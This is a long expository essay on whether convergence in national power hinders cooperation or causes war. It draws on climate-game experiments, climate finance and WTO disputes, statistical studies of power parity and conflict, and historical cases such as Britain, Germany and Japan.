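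Concern about relative gains is strongest when two countries are nearly equal and far ahead of everyone else. If both start with 100 and a deal adds 10 to one and 15 to the other, they end with 110 and 115, and one is now ahead. If the country that gains 15 starts with only 20, its partner is still about three times as strong after the deal. So relative gains should become a larger obstacle to cooperation if China alone catches up with the United States, and a smaller one if India and others follow. This depends on governments comparing themselves with all their rivals. American officials who watch only China will act as if it were their only rival, however many other countries have caught up.

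Public goods complicate the matter because both sides benefit from them. A stable climate gives neither country an advantage over the other, but a country that lets its rival pay for it can spend the money on something else. Disputes over relative gains are then mostly about how to divide the cost.

### What people do in the laboratory

*Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on whether unequal groups find it harder to divide such a cost. According to the discussion paper behind it, *Coordinating to Protect the Global Climate* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and Löschel), 240 students in Magdeburg played in groups of six. Each student had 40 euros and could put nothing, 2 euros or 4 euros into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 120 euros, the students in that group kept whatever they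 had left. If it did not, they had a 50 percent chance of losing it all.

The experimenters set each player's contributions for the first three rounds. In the equal groups, everyone paid 2 euros a round. In the unequal groups, three players paid 4 euros a round and three paid nothing, so half the group had 28 euros and half had 40 when they began choosing their own contributions. The richer players therefore owed their position to past free-riding, much as early industrialisers owe some of their wealth to past emissions. In some groups, players could also make non-binding pledges about how much they would give.

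Each version had ten groups. Without announcements, five equal groups and two unequal ones reached the target. With announcements, seven equal groups and six unequal ones did. Without announcements, the unequal groups that failed still raised 95.50 euros on average, compared with 70 for the equal groups that failed. According to Tavoni and colleagues, inequality made it harder for players to coordinate but did not make them less willing to pay. In every unequal group that succeeded, the richer players removed the inequality by paying more in the later rounds.

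Ten groups is a small sample. If inequality made no difference, a gap of five to two or wider in the same direction would still occur by chance about one time in six. The evidence for the effect of announcements is stronger, since they helped both kinds of group, and the combined difference would occur by chance only about one time in 18. Results from other experiments on inequality differ. *Fairness views and cooperation under varying levels of economic inequality* describes the evidence as mixed. In the climate game described in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, all groups, equal and unequal, reached their targets, but the poorer players did more than their share.

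Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) found in *Social dilemmas among unequals* that some inequality can help cooperation. They recruited 436 people online and paired them for at least 20 rounds. In each round the two players received 100 tokens between them and chose how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each contribution by a factor that measured the player's productivity, then split the total equally between the two. In the simplest version the factor was 1.6 for both players, so if both gave everything, each got back 80 tokens.

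A player who starts with 50 tokens gains by cooperating. A player who starts with 90 does better to keep them, whatever the poorer player does. Extreme inequality prevents cooperation because the poor player has too little to offer or withhold. At 75 tokens, cooperation is possible but fragile. A rich player who keeps everything for one round gains 15 tokens, then loses only 5 a round if the partner stops contributing for good.

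The next table applies Hauser and colleagues' condition to their five treatments. The fourth column shows the minimum chance of another round needed for both players to keep contributing everything.

| Treatment | Tokens (players 1 and 2) | Productivity (players 1 and 2) | Chance of another round needed | Gain if both give everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 25% | 60% |
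| Unequal tokens | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 75% | 60% |
| Unequal productivity | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 37% | 60% |
| Richer player more productive | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 23% | 75% |
| Richer player less productive | 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | Impossible | 45% |

The players behaved much as the theory predicts. Pairs in which the richer player was also more productive gained the most in total. When the richer player was less productive, contributions fell sharply, and many rich players matched the 25 tokens their partner gave and kept their other 50.

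These two experiments seem to conflict because the players faced different tasks. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, tested both tasks with more than 1,600 participants in Beijing. When every contribution added to the reward, giving more money to the more productive player again produced the largest gain. When contributions counted only if they reached a threshold, giving the players unequal amounts reduced the gain, whichever player was more productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two players had different ideas of a fair split. The richer one may think that both should pay the same amount, and the poorer one that both should pay the same share of what they have.

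Convergence should then help most when countries have to reach a fixed target together, such as eradicating a disease. Its effect on cutting emissions is less clear, because every tonne avoided helps a little, though some parts of the climate may change abruptly past a certain point. A dollar also often cuts more emissions in a poorer country that burns a lot of coal than in a richer one. That resembles the worst row of the table, where the money is in one place and its productive uses are in another. Rich countries can get around this by paying for cuts elsewhere, which is one purpose of climate finance.

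These results don't justify much broader conclusions. The online players used money the experimenters gave them and earned an average bonus of 1.70 dollars, whereas a finance minister spends taxpayers' money and has to explain it to voters. Governments also choose their own rules, can threaten each other over unrelated matters, and negotiate in groups of nearly 200. The experiments made players more equal by dividing a fixed sum more evenly, but convergence between nations usually increases total wealth. Hilbe, who worked on both Hauser and colleagues' experiment and the Beijing one, told Nautilus that solving the simple model does not solve climate change. The disagreements about fairness are the part most likely to apply to real negotiations, since diplomats have them too.

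### The climate list of 1992

In *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, Zeckhauser observes that each nation argues for whichever principle of sharing emissions cuts would favour it. The 1992 United Nations climate convention tried to settle part of the argument by listing the countries that would help developing countries pay for climate action. The list included all 24 countries then in the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, though Turkey later had its name removed. Countries are not added automatically when their income passes a threshold, and they can join the list only if they consent.

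Incomes have changed a great deal since then. Singapore and South Korea are not on the list, but Singapore now has about the same income per head as the United States, and South Korea is richer per head than Greece or Portugal, which are on it. China, which has the largest annual emissions, is the hardest case because it ranks much higher by total output than by income per head. An American negotiator can cite China's total output to argue that it should pay, while a Chinese negotiator can cite its income per head, or its emissions since 1850, to argue that it should not. India has a much stronger claim to receive help because its income per head is only about 3 percent of America's, even though its economy is also one of the largest.

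The dispute blocked agreement at first. In 1997 the American Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that set limits for rich countries without setting them for developing ones over the same period. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted a few months later, set no limits for developing countries, and the United States never ratified it. Many senators had China's growth in mind, but plenty of them also disliked the cost to American industry and might have voted the same way if China had been stagnating.

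Governments avoided the problem in the Paris Agreement of 2015 by asking every country to set its own emissions target. That brought China, India and the rest into the same system, but it also made the targets voluntary. So far they have added up to too little. They resemble the announcements in the Magdeburg experiment, except that the students could see at once whether their promises added up to enough.

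For climate finance, governments kept the old list of developed countries obliged to pay. These countries had promised 100 billion dollars a year by 2020 but reached that sum only in 2022. At the Baku conference in 2024, they wanted China and the Gulf states to contribute to the next goal. Governments set a target of at least 300 billion dollars a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". They encouraged developing countries to contribute voluntarily, without any change to their status. They also agreed that all climate lending by the multilateral development banks could count toward the target, including the part that rests on capital from China and other developing shareholders. Developing countries had asked for far more, and India's delegate objected as soon as the chair declared the decision adopted. At Belém in 2025, governments agreed to spend two more years discussing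 climate finance, including developed countries' obligation to provide it.

Some new countries have still begun to pay. South Korea and Mexico gave to the Green Climate Fund early on, and the United Arab Emirates pledged 100 million dollars to a fund for climate damage in 2023, as much as Germany. China said at Baku that it had provided and mobilised about 177 billion yuan for other developing countries since 2016, which is roughly 3 billion dollars a year, or 1 percent of the Baku goal. Convergence has therefore both obstructed agreement and added contributors, but the new contributions are still small and voluntary. The older contributors are not reliable either. The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026, at least as much because of a change of president as because of any change in relative wealth.

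### Developing countries at the World Trade Organization

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) decide for themselves whether they are developing countries, and about two thirds say they are. The status brings longer deadlines and lighter obligations, known as special and differential treatment. The countries that open their markets without asking for such allowances bear the burden of cooperation on trade.

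Convergence strained the Doha round of trade talks by making the original bargain look unfair to the United States before developing countries were rich enough to give it up. When the talks began in 2001, members agreed that developing countries would make smaller concessions. By 2008 China was one of the world's largest exporters, and American negotiators wanted more from China, India and Brazil. The talks broke down that July, chiefly over how easily developing countries could raise tariffs against a surge of farm imports. India was defending farmers who were still very poor despite its economic growth, and the United States was protecting its own farm subsidies.

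In 2019 the United States proposed that the World Trade Organization deny special treatment in future talks to any country that met one of four tests: belonging to the OECD or applying to join, belonging to the G20, having a high income by the World Bank's definition, or accounting for at least half a percent of world goods trade. The last test would have covered several countries that are still poor per head. Members did not adopt the proposal, but Brazil, Singapore and South Korea said they would stop asking for special treatment in new negotiations. Brazil did so in exchange for American support for its application to join the OECD.

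China followed in September 2025, when Premier Li Qiang announced in New York that it would seek no new special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. China still calls itself a developing country and keeps its existing allowances, which are sometimes modest. For example, it may exempt farm support worth up to 8.5 percent of production from the usual limits, compared with 5 percent for developed countries and 10 percent for most developing ones. China gave up little at the time, since the WTO had few large negotiations under way. But the announcement removes one of the main American objections to a future deal and makes it harder for other large developing economies to refuse to do the same.

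Some members had already cooperated without settling who counts as developing. In 2015 a group of just over 50, including China, agreed to abolish tariffs on 201 information technology products. They extended the cuts to every WTO member, including those that offered nothing in return. The group could do this because it accounted for about 90 percent of world trade in the products, so the free riders were too small to matter. China was too large a producer for the others to leave out, and it stood to gain enough to join them.

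## Whether equal power predicts conflict in the statistical record

Power transition theorists expect nearly equal states to fight more often than unequal ones, and balance-of-power theorists expect them to fight less often. Political scientists have tried to settle the question by comparing the power of every pair of states in each year since 1816 and checking which kinds of pairs clashed most. Equal pairs have generally clashed somewhat more often than unequal ones, but it is doubtful that equality is the reason.

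### How the tests work

Researchers call a pair of states a dyad and usually treat each dyad in each year as one observation, so France and Germany in 1880 and in 1881 count as two. Forty states form 780 pairs and 200 states form 19,900, so most observations come from the decades after decolonisation increased the number of states. The dataset Fogg (2009) built for *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, an MIT student thesis, has more than 571,000 observations from 1821 to 2001.

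For each observation, researchers record whether a militarised dispute began. *Not All Bonds Are Created Equal* (2025) quotes the standard definition, which requires that a government deliberately and openly threatened, displayed or used force against another state. Counting disputes gives researchers far more cases than counting wars. The Correlates of War project, which compiles most of these records, lists only 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. But the category of disputes can include both a coastguard seizing a foreign fishing boat and Germany's attack on Poland in 1939.

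Researchers then estimate how the chance of a dispute varies with the balance of power, usually adjusting for distance, shared borders, the presence of a major power and the number of years since the two states last clashed. Without these adjustments, the results would mainly reflect geography, because most pairs of states, such as Fogg's example of Nicaragua and Madagascar, have nothing to fight over and no way to reach each other.

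### How researchers measure power

Most studies measure power with the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, which *Kantian fractionalization predicts the conflict propensity of the international system* (2014) describes as the most common measure in the field. A state's CINC score is the average of its percentage shares of the world total for six components. The table shows the calculation for the hypothetical countries A and B, using rounded figures close to recent ones for the United States and China.

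| Component | A's share of world total | B's share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 4% | 17% |
| Urban population | 6% | 20% |
| Iron and steel production | 4% | 54% |
| Energy consumption | 15% | 27% |
| Military spending | 37% | 12% |
| Military personnel | 6% | 10% |
| Average (the index) | 12% | 23.3% |

B's total output was only 62 percent of A's in the original example, and here B spends a third as much as A on its military, yet the index rates it almost twice as powerful. Steel accounts for much of the difference. Without it, A scores 13.6 and B 17.2, which puts A at 79 percent of B's level, just below the usual threshold for parity. One component can therefore decide whether researchers class two countries as equals. Steel was a reasonable sign of military strength in 1914 but is a much poorer one now. In the 1980s the index also ranked the Soviet Union above the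 United States, although Soviet total output never reached half the American level.

Some of the underlying figures are also uncertain. The compilers can trace 95 percent of the energy data to an identifiable source, but only 44 percent of the iron and steel data directly. They give no quality ratings for either military component.

In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) tested whether the index could predict how militarised disputes ended. The usual measure of relative power, which compares two states' index scores, did barely better than random guessing. Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to predict outcomes from the same six components without requiring equal weights. The resulting measure, which estimates each side's chance of winning, predicts outcomes about ten times better, so the raw data are more informative than the index built from them.

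However, dispute outcomes are hard to predict from any measure of power. A state that is sure to lose will often give way before a dispute starts, so many of the easiest outcomes to predict never enter the records. Many disputes also end without a winner, and the weaker side sometimes prevails because it cares more about the issue. Even so, a measure that predicts outcomes so poorly is a weak basis for claims about what happens when two states become equally powerful.

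Other researchers subtract the costs of running a country from gross measures of power. Beckley's net measure predicts the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes over the past 200 years more accurately than gross measures do, according to the summary of his work in National Affairs' *World order*. *The Balance of Power and War* plays down the choice of measure because all the common ones are strongly correlated. That holds across all states, since any sensible measure ranks India above Bhutan, but the choice can reverse the order of two countries near the top, such as A and B.

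The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, accepts that the index can help researchers describe broad historical patterns, though with mixed success. It argues that treating such a number as a measure of a state's general ability to impose its will is a category mistake, because power depends on who is trying to influence whom, and over what.

### Studies that link parity to conflict

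Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) ranked the conditions that made war between two countries more likely from 1816 to 1965. In order, they were a shared border, the lack of an alliance, the lack of an advanced economy, the lack of a democratic government, and the lack of an overwhelming advantage (roughly ten to one) on either side. This is good evidence that very unequal pairs seldom fight, but much weaker evidence that a pair at five to four is in more danger than a pair at three to one. China and India each already have more than a tenth of American total output, so they would have crossed the ten-to-one threshold if it applied to output.

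Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner tested power transition theory more directly in 1996. They argued that regions have their own hierarchies, so two South American neighbours might fight over local leadership even though neither could challenge the United States. To decide which states belonged to the same hierarchy, they estimated how quickly each state's power declined with distance and difficult terrain. Unlike Organski and Kugler, they also measured dissatisfaction, by looking for unusually rapid military build-ups. Wars were more likely when two states were about equal in power and when the challenger was building up its forces unusually fast.

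But a government may also arm quickly because it already expects a war, so a build-up is an unreliable sign that it dislikes the international order. Fogg also objects to the regional boundaries. Lemke's later work put China and India in separate regions because of the Himalayas, yet they fought a war there in 1962.

William Reed suggested in 2003 that parity is dangerous because states are least certain about their relative strength when they are nearly equal. Suppose A has 100 units of military strength, and its estimate of B's strength could be wrong by 20 percent either way. If B has about 100 units, A's share of their combined strength could be anywhere from 45 to 56 percent. If B has only about 10, the range is 89 to 93 percent. If each side's chance of winning equals its share, the two governments could disagree about A's chance by ten percentage points in the first case and only three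 in the second. Near parity, there is therefore more room for the bluffing and misjudgement that Fearon described, though governments may also study an equal more carefully than a weak neighbour.

*The Balance of Power and War* uses data from 1816 to 2014 to test the link between relative power and conflict in two ways, which give opposite answers. The first test looks at which state in a pair starts a confrontation. The stronger state is more likely to do so, which seems to support balance-of-power theory. The second test looks only at which pairs had a confrontation, regardless of who started it. Unequal pairs had fewer, which seems to support power transition theory. The textbook's author does not know why the results differ.

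One likely reason is that the two tests measure different things. In a hypothetical sample, 1,000 yearly observations of equal pairs include ten confrontations, and 1,000 of unequal pairs include six, four of them started by the stronger state. Equal pairs then have more confrontations overall, while the stronger state in an unequal pair starts twice as many as the weaker one. A balance-of-power theorist and a power transition theorist could both cite these figures accurately.

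In the textbook's first test, a state's odds of starting a confrontation are about 21 percent higher against a rival with a tenth of its power than against an equal. By comparison, being neighbours by land or sea multiplies the odds by about 23, and having a major power in the pair multiplies them by about three. According to the textbook, the balance of power makes a negligible difference to the chance of conflict in either test.

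### Why large states fight more

In *Gravitating toward War* (2008), Håvard Hegre argued that researchers had paid too much attention to the ratio of power between two states and too little to their size. He borrowed the gravity model, in which two large bodies close together attract each other most strongly. Large states have more soldiers and more interests to defend, so they should clash with others more often, especially nearby. He reported that size and distance together were more strongly related to conflict than anything else researchers had found in studies of this kind.

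Leaving out size can distort the apparent effect of parity. Suppose the number of disputes between two states depends only on their sizes and is proportional to the product of the two. There are four small states of size 1 and two large states of size 8. If a pair of small states has 1 dispute per thousand years, a large state and a small one have 8, and the two large states have 64. The seven equal pairs, six of them small, average 10 disputes, while the eight unequal pairs average 8. A researcher who ignored size would conclude that parity causes conflict, although it has no effect in this example.

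With ten small states instead of four, the average for equal pairs falls to about 2.4, while the average for unequal pairs stays at 8. The same researcher would now conclude that parity prevents conflict. The direction of the error therefore depends on the number of small states in the data, which rose sharply in the twentieth century.

After taking size into account, Hegre still found signs that unequal pairs fight less. But he also found that when one country alone becomes more powerful, the risk of conflict rises, even if the pair becomes less equal. For example, if doubling either state's power raised the risk by 40 percent because of size, and doubling the ratio between them lowered it by 20 percent, then doubling the stronger state's power would raise the risk by 12 percent overall.

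| Change in a pair that starts at 100 and 25 | New powers | Pair becomes | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker state doubles | 100 and 50 | More equal | Up 75% |
| Stronger state doubles | 200 and 25 | Less equal | Up 12% |
| Stronger state halves | 50 and 25 | More equal | Down 11% |

These percentages are invented, but they show why it matters how two states become more equal. When the weaker state grows, the risk rises both because that state is larger and because the pair is more equal. When the stronger state declines, greater equality raises the risk but the state's smaller size lowers it. Preserving a lead by growing faster could also be dangerous, which is a problem for the view that American dominance is the safest arrangement.

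However, Hegre's result comes mainly from comparing different pairs of states, which may be a poor guide to what happens when one state grows. Large countries differ from small ones in many lasting ways. Russia borders more countries than Portugal does, and still would if its economy shrank by half. It might also have disputes with about as many countries as before.

### Why equal pairs differ from the start

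Gibler's *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* (2017) makes a related objection to the whole parity literature. He argues that states' capabilities are largely static, so the balance of power between two states usually changes little. Studies that seem to show what happens when states become equal therefore mostly compare pairs that have always been equal with pairs that never were.

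Pairs of states that start out equal also differ from other pairs in other ways. New states tend to appear in groups, usually when an empire collapses. Most of Spain's American colonies became independent within about 20 years of one another. They had weak governments, similar resources and uncertain borders, and many were next to each other. If two of them later fought over a border, a researcher would record a dispute between equals, but proximity and the uncertain border might explain it better than equality does.

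Gibler tested this with several measures of the conditions under which states had entered the international system. Each measure, used alone, removed the statistical link between parity and the start of disputes from 1816 to 2001. He also found no link between parity and war in that period.

Gibler credits Marc Hutchison with pointing out that most wars are between unequal states or coalitions. That alone is weak evidence against a link between equal power and war, because most pairs of states are unequal. If 90 percent of pairs were unequal and fought 80 percent of the wars, an equal pair would still be more than twice as likely to fight as an unequal one. Gibler's own tests are more persuasive because they compare how often each kind of pair fights.

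A supporter of power transition theory could reply that equality and the conditions of entry are so closely correlated that statistics can hardly separate their effects. Two neighbours that became independent together might fight over a border partly because neither is strong enough to make the other give way. The index also measures power so poorly that a real but modest effect of parity might not show up.

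The strongest reply is that Organski's theory is about one country overtaking another, which most pairs in the data never experience. Gibler's findings are therefore a weak test of whether it is dangerous for China to overtake the United States. But they count just as strongly against any argument that uses thousands of other pairs as evidence of that danger.

### Expected shifts in power

The commitment problem predicts war when a state expects to be much weaker later, whether or not it is near parity now. Testing this requires knowing what leaders expected, but standard datasets record only the power states had at the time. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model of states' future power and used its forecasts in place of leaders' expectations. They found that the more a state's chance of winning a future war was forecast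 to rise, the more likely another state was to start a war against it.

This supports Fearon's and Powell's explanation of preventive war better than the parity studies do. But a model's forecasts can differ greatly from what leaders believed. Japan's prospects in 1904 might have looked better in a model's forecast than they did to the Russian government, which could not have acted on a forecast it had never seen.

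Fogg found that faster changes in relative power also went with a higher probability of war, which fits the logic of the commitment problem. He had expected the established state to start many of these wars, and found that the dissatisfied state usually did not provoke them. He also reports that considering power and distance together improves predictions, much as Hegre's gravity model suggests. His results are less reliable than published work because they come from a student thesis that uses the standard index.

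### Power and benefits together

Powell expected conflict to depend on whether each state's share of the benefits matches its share of the power. Reed and several co-authors examined that relationship in 2008, using the standard measure of relative power. When Carroll and Kenkel repeated the analysis with their better measure, one of the main conclusions changed. They found conflict is always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits has a preponderance of power. In Powell's worked case, a state with 80 percent of the power and 20 percent of the benefits would also face the maximum risk of war, one quarter.

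Carroll and Kenkel also repeated 18 other studies that had included power as a control. Their measure usually improved the fit, both on the data used for estimation and on data held back for testing. This doesn't mean the original conclusions were wrong, but the 2008 study shows that a conclusion about power itself can depend on a measure that hardly predicts who wins.

*Power, territory, and interstate conflict* tests a similar idea using disputed land, which is much easier to identify than a state's share of the benefits of international order. When the weaker state holds the land, the chance of conflict increases as the state that wants it grows stronger. A growing country may therefore be more dangerous to a weak neighbour than to the leading state. China's growth has brought it closer to equal power with the United States and put it much further ahead of the Philippines, which holds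 reefs that China claims. Studies that examine one pair of states at a time can count the first change as a move towards parity and the second as a move away from it, though both come from the same growth.

### Applying the results to convergence

None of the index's six components measures income per head. A country could catch up with richer ones mainly through software, finance and health care with little change in its score, or raise its score by building steelworks and drafting soldiers while its people stayed poor. Studies that measure development directly, such as those by Boehmer and Sobek and by Gartzke, are therefore better tests of whether prosperous countries fight less. Bremer's ranking gives some support to the idea that they do, since the lack of an advanced economy raised the risk of war more than the lack of an overwhelming advantage in power did.

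The large datasets are no more useful than Organski and Kugler's table for predicting what happens when great powers overtake each other. A dataset with half a million observations includes many more pairs of countries, but they are mostly minor powers, and only a few of the overtakings are among leading states. Observing the same two countries every year for 50 years also gives only one example of how their rivalry developed. Researchers can adjust their estimates for repeated observations of a pair, but the adjustment doesn't add new cases.

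Applying results from ordinary pairs of states to great powers assumes that what makes Bolivia and Paraguay fight also makes the United States and China fight. Moul (2003), in *Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers, 1816-1989*, criticises earlier work for mixing ordinary balances of power with nuclear deterrence and for overlooking geography and alliances. Two states with identical index scores are not equal in power if only one has a secure nuclear arsenal or three strong allies.

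Distance causes a similar problem. The index measures power at home, but armies weaken as they travel because they need ships, bases and long supply lines. If A lost half its usable strength crossing an ocean to fight near B, it would need twice B's strength at home to be equal where they fought. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that researchers have generally overlooked this, and notes that they still disagree about whether parity or preponderance is more likely to cause disputes.

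Most pairs of states never come close to war, so even a large proportional increase in their risk may be small in absolute terms. Suppose a pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a dispute each year and parity increases it by half. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one dispute rises from about 3 percent to 4.4 percent. For two rivals with a 10 percent chance each year, the same proportional increase raises the 30-year figure from about 96 percent to over 99 percent, but a dispute was almost certain anyway. The greater concern for those two is that a dispute becomes a war, and great powers have fought too few wars for these methods to estimate that risk.

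## Why some overtakings led to war and others did not

Overtakings among great powers are rare, but historians know a lot about each one, including what ministers and admirals told each other at the time. That evidence helps show whether governments had the motives that theorists attribute to them.

The table below compares six pairs of countries, using the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of total output, which adjust for purchasing power. The fourth column gives the average yearly rise in the follower's share of the pair's combined output, a rough measure of how fast power shifted.

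| Follower and leader | Period | Follower's output relative to leader's | Yearly rise in share (points) | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain | 1870–1913 | 98% to 230% | 0.5 | No |
| Germany and Britain | 1870–1913 | 72% to 106% | 0.2 | Yes |
| Japan and United States | 1920–1938 | 16% to 22% | 0.2 | Yes |
| Soviet Union and United States | 1950–1973 | 35% to 43% | 0.2 | No |
| West Germany and Britain | 1950–1973 | 62% to 121% | 0.7 | No |
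| Japan and United States | 1950–1990 | 11% to 40% | 0.5 | No |

The three fastest shifts were all peaceful, and both wars followed slow ones, which suggests that a follower's growth rate is a poor predictor of war. This doesn't refute the commitment problem, because averages over decades hide sudden changes in military strength, and two states also need something to fight over.

### Why Britain gave way to one rival and not the other

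Total American output passed Britain's in the early 1870s and that of the whole British Empire by 1916, according to the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, the Harvard collection behind Graham Allison's list. The two countries nearly quarrelled in 1895, when the United States insisted on arbitration of a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana. Fear of war caused a panic on the New York Stock Exchange. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, told his finance minister that war with America in the near future had become "something more than a possibility".

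Britain accepted arbitration. By the end of 1903 it had also let the United States control the future Panama Canal and had lost most of a dispute over the border between Alaska and Canada. It got only better relations in return.

Salisbury considered preventive war only in hindsight, regretting that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War, when it could still have reduced American power to a manageable level. By 1901 the minister in charge of the navy believed the Americans could afford to build a larger navy than Britain's whenever they chose. In 1904 the senior admiral thought Britain would certainly lose a war with the United States, and that preparing for one was a waste of time. The Americas also had no other strong power that Britain could recruit as an ally.

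Britain's concessions fit Powell's argument that war is least likely when the division of benefits between states matches the division of power. Britain made them while they still required little sacrifice, since none threatened its food supply or safety.

Germany's economy was only slightly larger than Britain's in 1913, but it had grown fast in the industries that mattered for war. Between 1860 and 1913 its share of world manufacturing rose from 4.8 to 14.8 percent, while Britain's fell from 19.9 to 13.6 percent. Germany made half as much steel as Britain before 1870 and twice as much by 1914. Germany was also much closer to Britain than the United States was. Although American naval tonnage nearly tripled between 1900 and 1910, the Admiralty quietly stopped counting the American fleet among those it had to match. But when Germany built battleships across the North Sea, Britain outbuilt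 it and strengthened its ties with France and Russia.

In *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change*, the political scientists Rasler and Thompson describe declining leaders as choosing which challengers to fight. They name four influences on that choice: how near the challenger is, how similar its government and culture are to the leader's, how much it depends on sea trade, and how innovative it is. The United States was both farther from Britain than Germany was and culturally closer to it, so comparing the two challengers can't show whether distance or culture mattered more.

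Britain gave way to the United States partly to concentrate its ships against Germany, so the rivalry that ended in war with Germany helped keep the American overtaking peaceful. Rasler and Thompson point out that Britain had replaced the Dutch Republic as leader while fighting beside it against France. The United States likewise replaced Britain during wars in which the two were allies.

### Two different fears in 1914

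Britain's fear of Germany helps explain why Britain joined the war in August 1914, but not why Germany risked a general war in July, when its leaders were more worried about Russia.

Russia's economy barely gained on Germany's before the war. On Maddison's estimates, Russian output was about 95 percent of Germany's in 1900 and 98 percent in 1913. German generals were worried about Russia's army and railways. In 1913 Russia announced a large expansion of its army, which observers expected to outnumber Germany's by three to one in 1917. Germany planned to defeat France in the six weeks Russia would need to mobilise, but new railways built with French money would cut that time to two weeks. The rapid shift in power came from military investment, as Debs and Monteiro would expect.

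Allison's project classes Germany in 1914 as the rising power and Britain as the ruling one, though its summary also describes the rivalry with Russia. A single label cannot describe Germany's position, because it was rising relative to Britain but expected to decline relative to Russia. The classification also hides the question of who starts such wars and when. Levy complains that scholars have paid far too little attention to that question in *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), a set of reviews of a book by the political scientist Steve Chan.

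### Japan and the fear of blockade

In 1941 Japan attacked the United States, which had about five times its output. Power transition theorists expect a challenger to wait until it is nearly equal to the leader, and in the usual version of the commitment problem, the leader attacks first. *Growth, Import Dependence and War* (Bonfatti and O'Rourke, 2014) presents a model in which a follower can expect to become weaker even though its economy is growing fast.

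One model has a leader, a follower and a third country rich in raw materials. An army needs both industry and raw materials, and more of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. As the follower industrialises, workers leave farms and mines for factories, and it has to import more of its raw materials. In a war, the leader can use its navy to cut off those imports.

Suppose the follower's industry grows from 40 to 60 percent of the leader's. If trade continues in wartime, the follower's chance of winning equals its share of the two countries' combined industry, so it rises from 29 to 38 percent. Under an effective blockade, its chance changes with the square root of its industry multiplied by its home supply of raw materials, both measured against the leader's economy. If that supply halves while the follower's industry grows as before, a 20 percent chance of winning drops to about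 17 percent. The follower has become weaker despite growing faster than the leader, which gives it a reason to fight at once.

A follower whose imports are growing has a second reason to strike early, because the longer it waits, the more a blockade would hurt its people. Bonfatti and O'Rourke show that this can lead the follower to attack even if its chance of winning is steady or rising.

Japan fits the model well. Its industrial output grew by 6.7 percent a year between 1920 and 1938, compared with 1.2 percent in the United States, where the Depression had slowed growth. But just before the war Japan produced only about 17 percent of the iron ore and 20 percent of the crude oil it used. In 1936 two thirds of its oil came from the United States, the country most able to stop the supply.

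A group of Japanese officers concluded that Japan could be safe only if it controlled its own raw materials. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937. In the model, a follower can escape a blockade by conquering its supplier, though doing so may provoke the leader. In practice, the war in China increased Japan's need for imports and led the United States to ban exports of scrap iron and aviation fuel to Japan, and then of oil in the summer of 1941. Roosevelt had not intended a total oil ban, but the officials who carried out his order imposed one. By then American output was surging, and Japan's had fallen back to about 19 percent of it. Japanese leaders could expect to be weaker with every month they waited.

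Bonfatti and O'Rourke assume that the leader blockades only in wartime, so their model leaves out the American oil embargo that triggered the final crisis with Japan while the two countries were still at peace. They accept that racial ideology, honour and overconfidence influenced these decisions. Dean Acheson, who helped to run the embargo, later said that Washington had expected it to anger Japan but had not realised how much risk Japan's leaders would accept.

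The same reasoning helps explain some of the other cases. Hitler told his generals in 1937 that countries dependent on foreign trade were militarily weak because Britain controlled the sea routes. He meant to take land and raw materials in eastern Europe instead. Before 1914, 74 percent of Germany's imported food and raw materials came by sea. Bonfatti and O'Rourke don't claim that this dependence caused the First World War, but they think it contributed to the naval race and to Britain's decision to fight. The United States had so many raw materials of its own that Britain could not have starved it by blockade, so it did not have this reason to attack Britain.

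### Catching up under American protection

Western Europe's income per head rose from about 48 percent of the American level in 1950 to 68 percent in 1973. West Germany overtook Britain in total output over the same period, faster than the German Empire had. Nobody feared that this would lead to war.

West Germany had given up much of its freedom to turn wealth into military power. In 1954 it promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and it put its forces under the command of NATO, the American-led alliance. It had already joined France and four other countries in putting coal and steel under common control. This was the bargaining over power that Chadefaux describes, and it worked partly because American troops protected West Germany and reassured its neighbours.

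The Soviet threat also gave western European countries a reason to stay together, so the end of the Cold War tested whether their cooperation would last without it. Margaret Thatcher told President Bush she feared the Germans would "get in peace what Hitler could not get in war". France's president, François Mitterrand, considered closer nuclear cooperation with Britain as a counterweight. Germany accepted a limit of 370,000 on its armed forces in the 1990 treaty on reunification, and later became the strongest political voice in Europe without a matching military build-up. The institutions that the Soviet threat had helped to create survived, but American troops stayed too, and the Belfer Center thinks their presence undoubtedly influenced Germany's choice not to build up its military.

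Japan's rise worried Americans more, although its output came close to that of the United States only at market exchange rates. In 1991, George Friedman and Meredith LeBard published *The Coming War with Japan*.

The United States demanded concessions, and Japan mostly made them. It limited its car exports from 1981, and in 1985 it joined an agreement to weaken the dollar. The yen then roughly doubled in value within about two years. Japan was the rising country and conceded to the leader that protected it, unlike the earlier case in which Britain conceded to a rising United States.

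Japan in the 1980s is also the best test of Bonfatti and O'Rourke's argument. It imported almost all its oil and could not have protected its own sea routes, so it was at least as exposed to an American blockade as in 1941. It spent only about 1 percent of its output on defence and relied on the American navy to keep those routes open. Dependence on imports led Japan to war in 1941, when it expected the United States to use that dependence against it, but not in the 1980s, when the two countries were allies.

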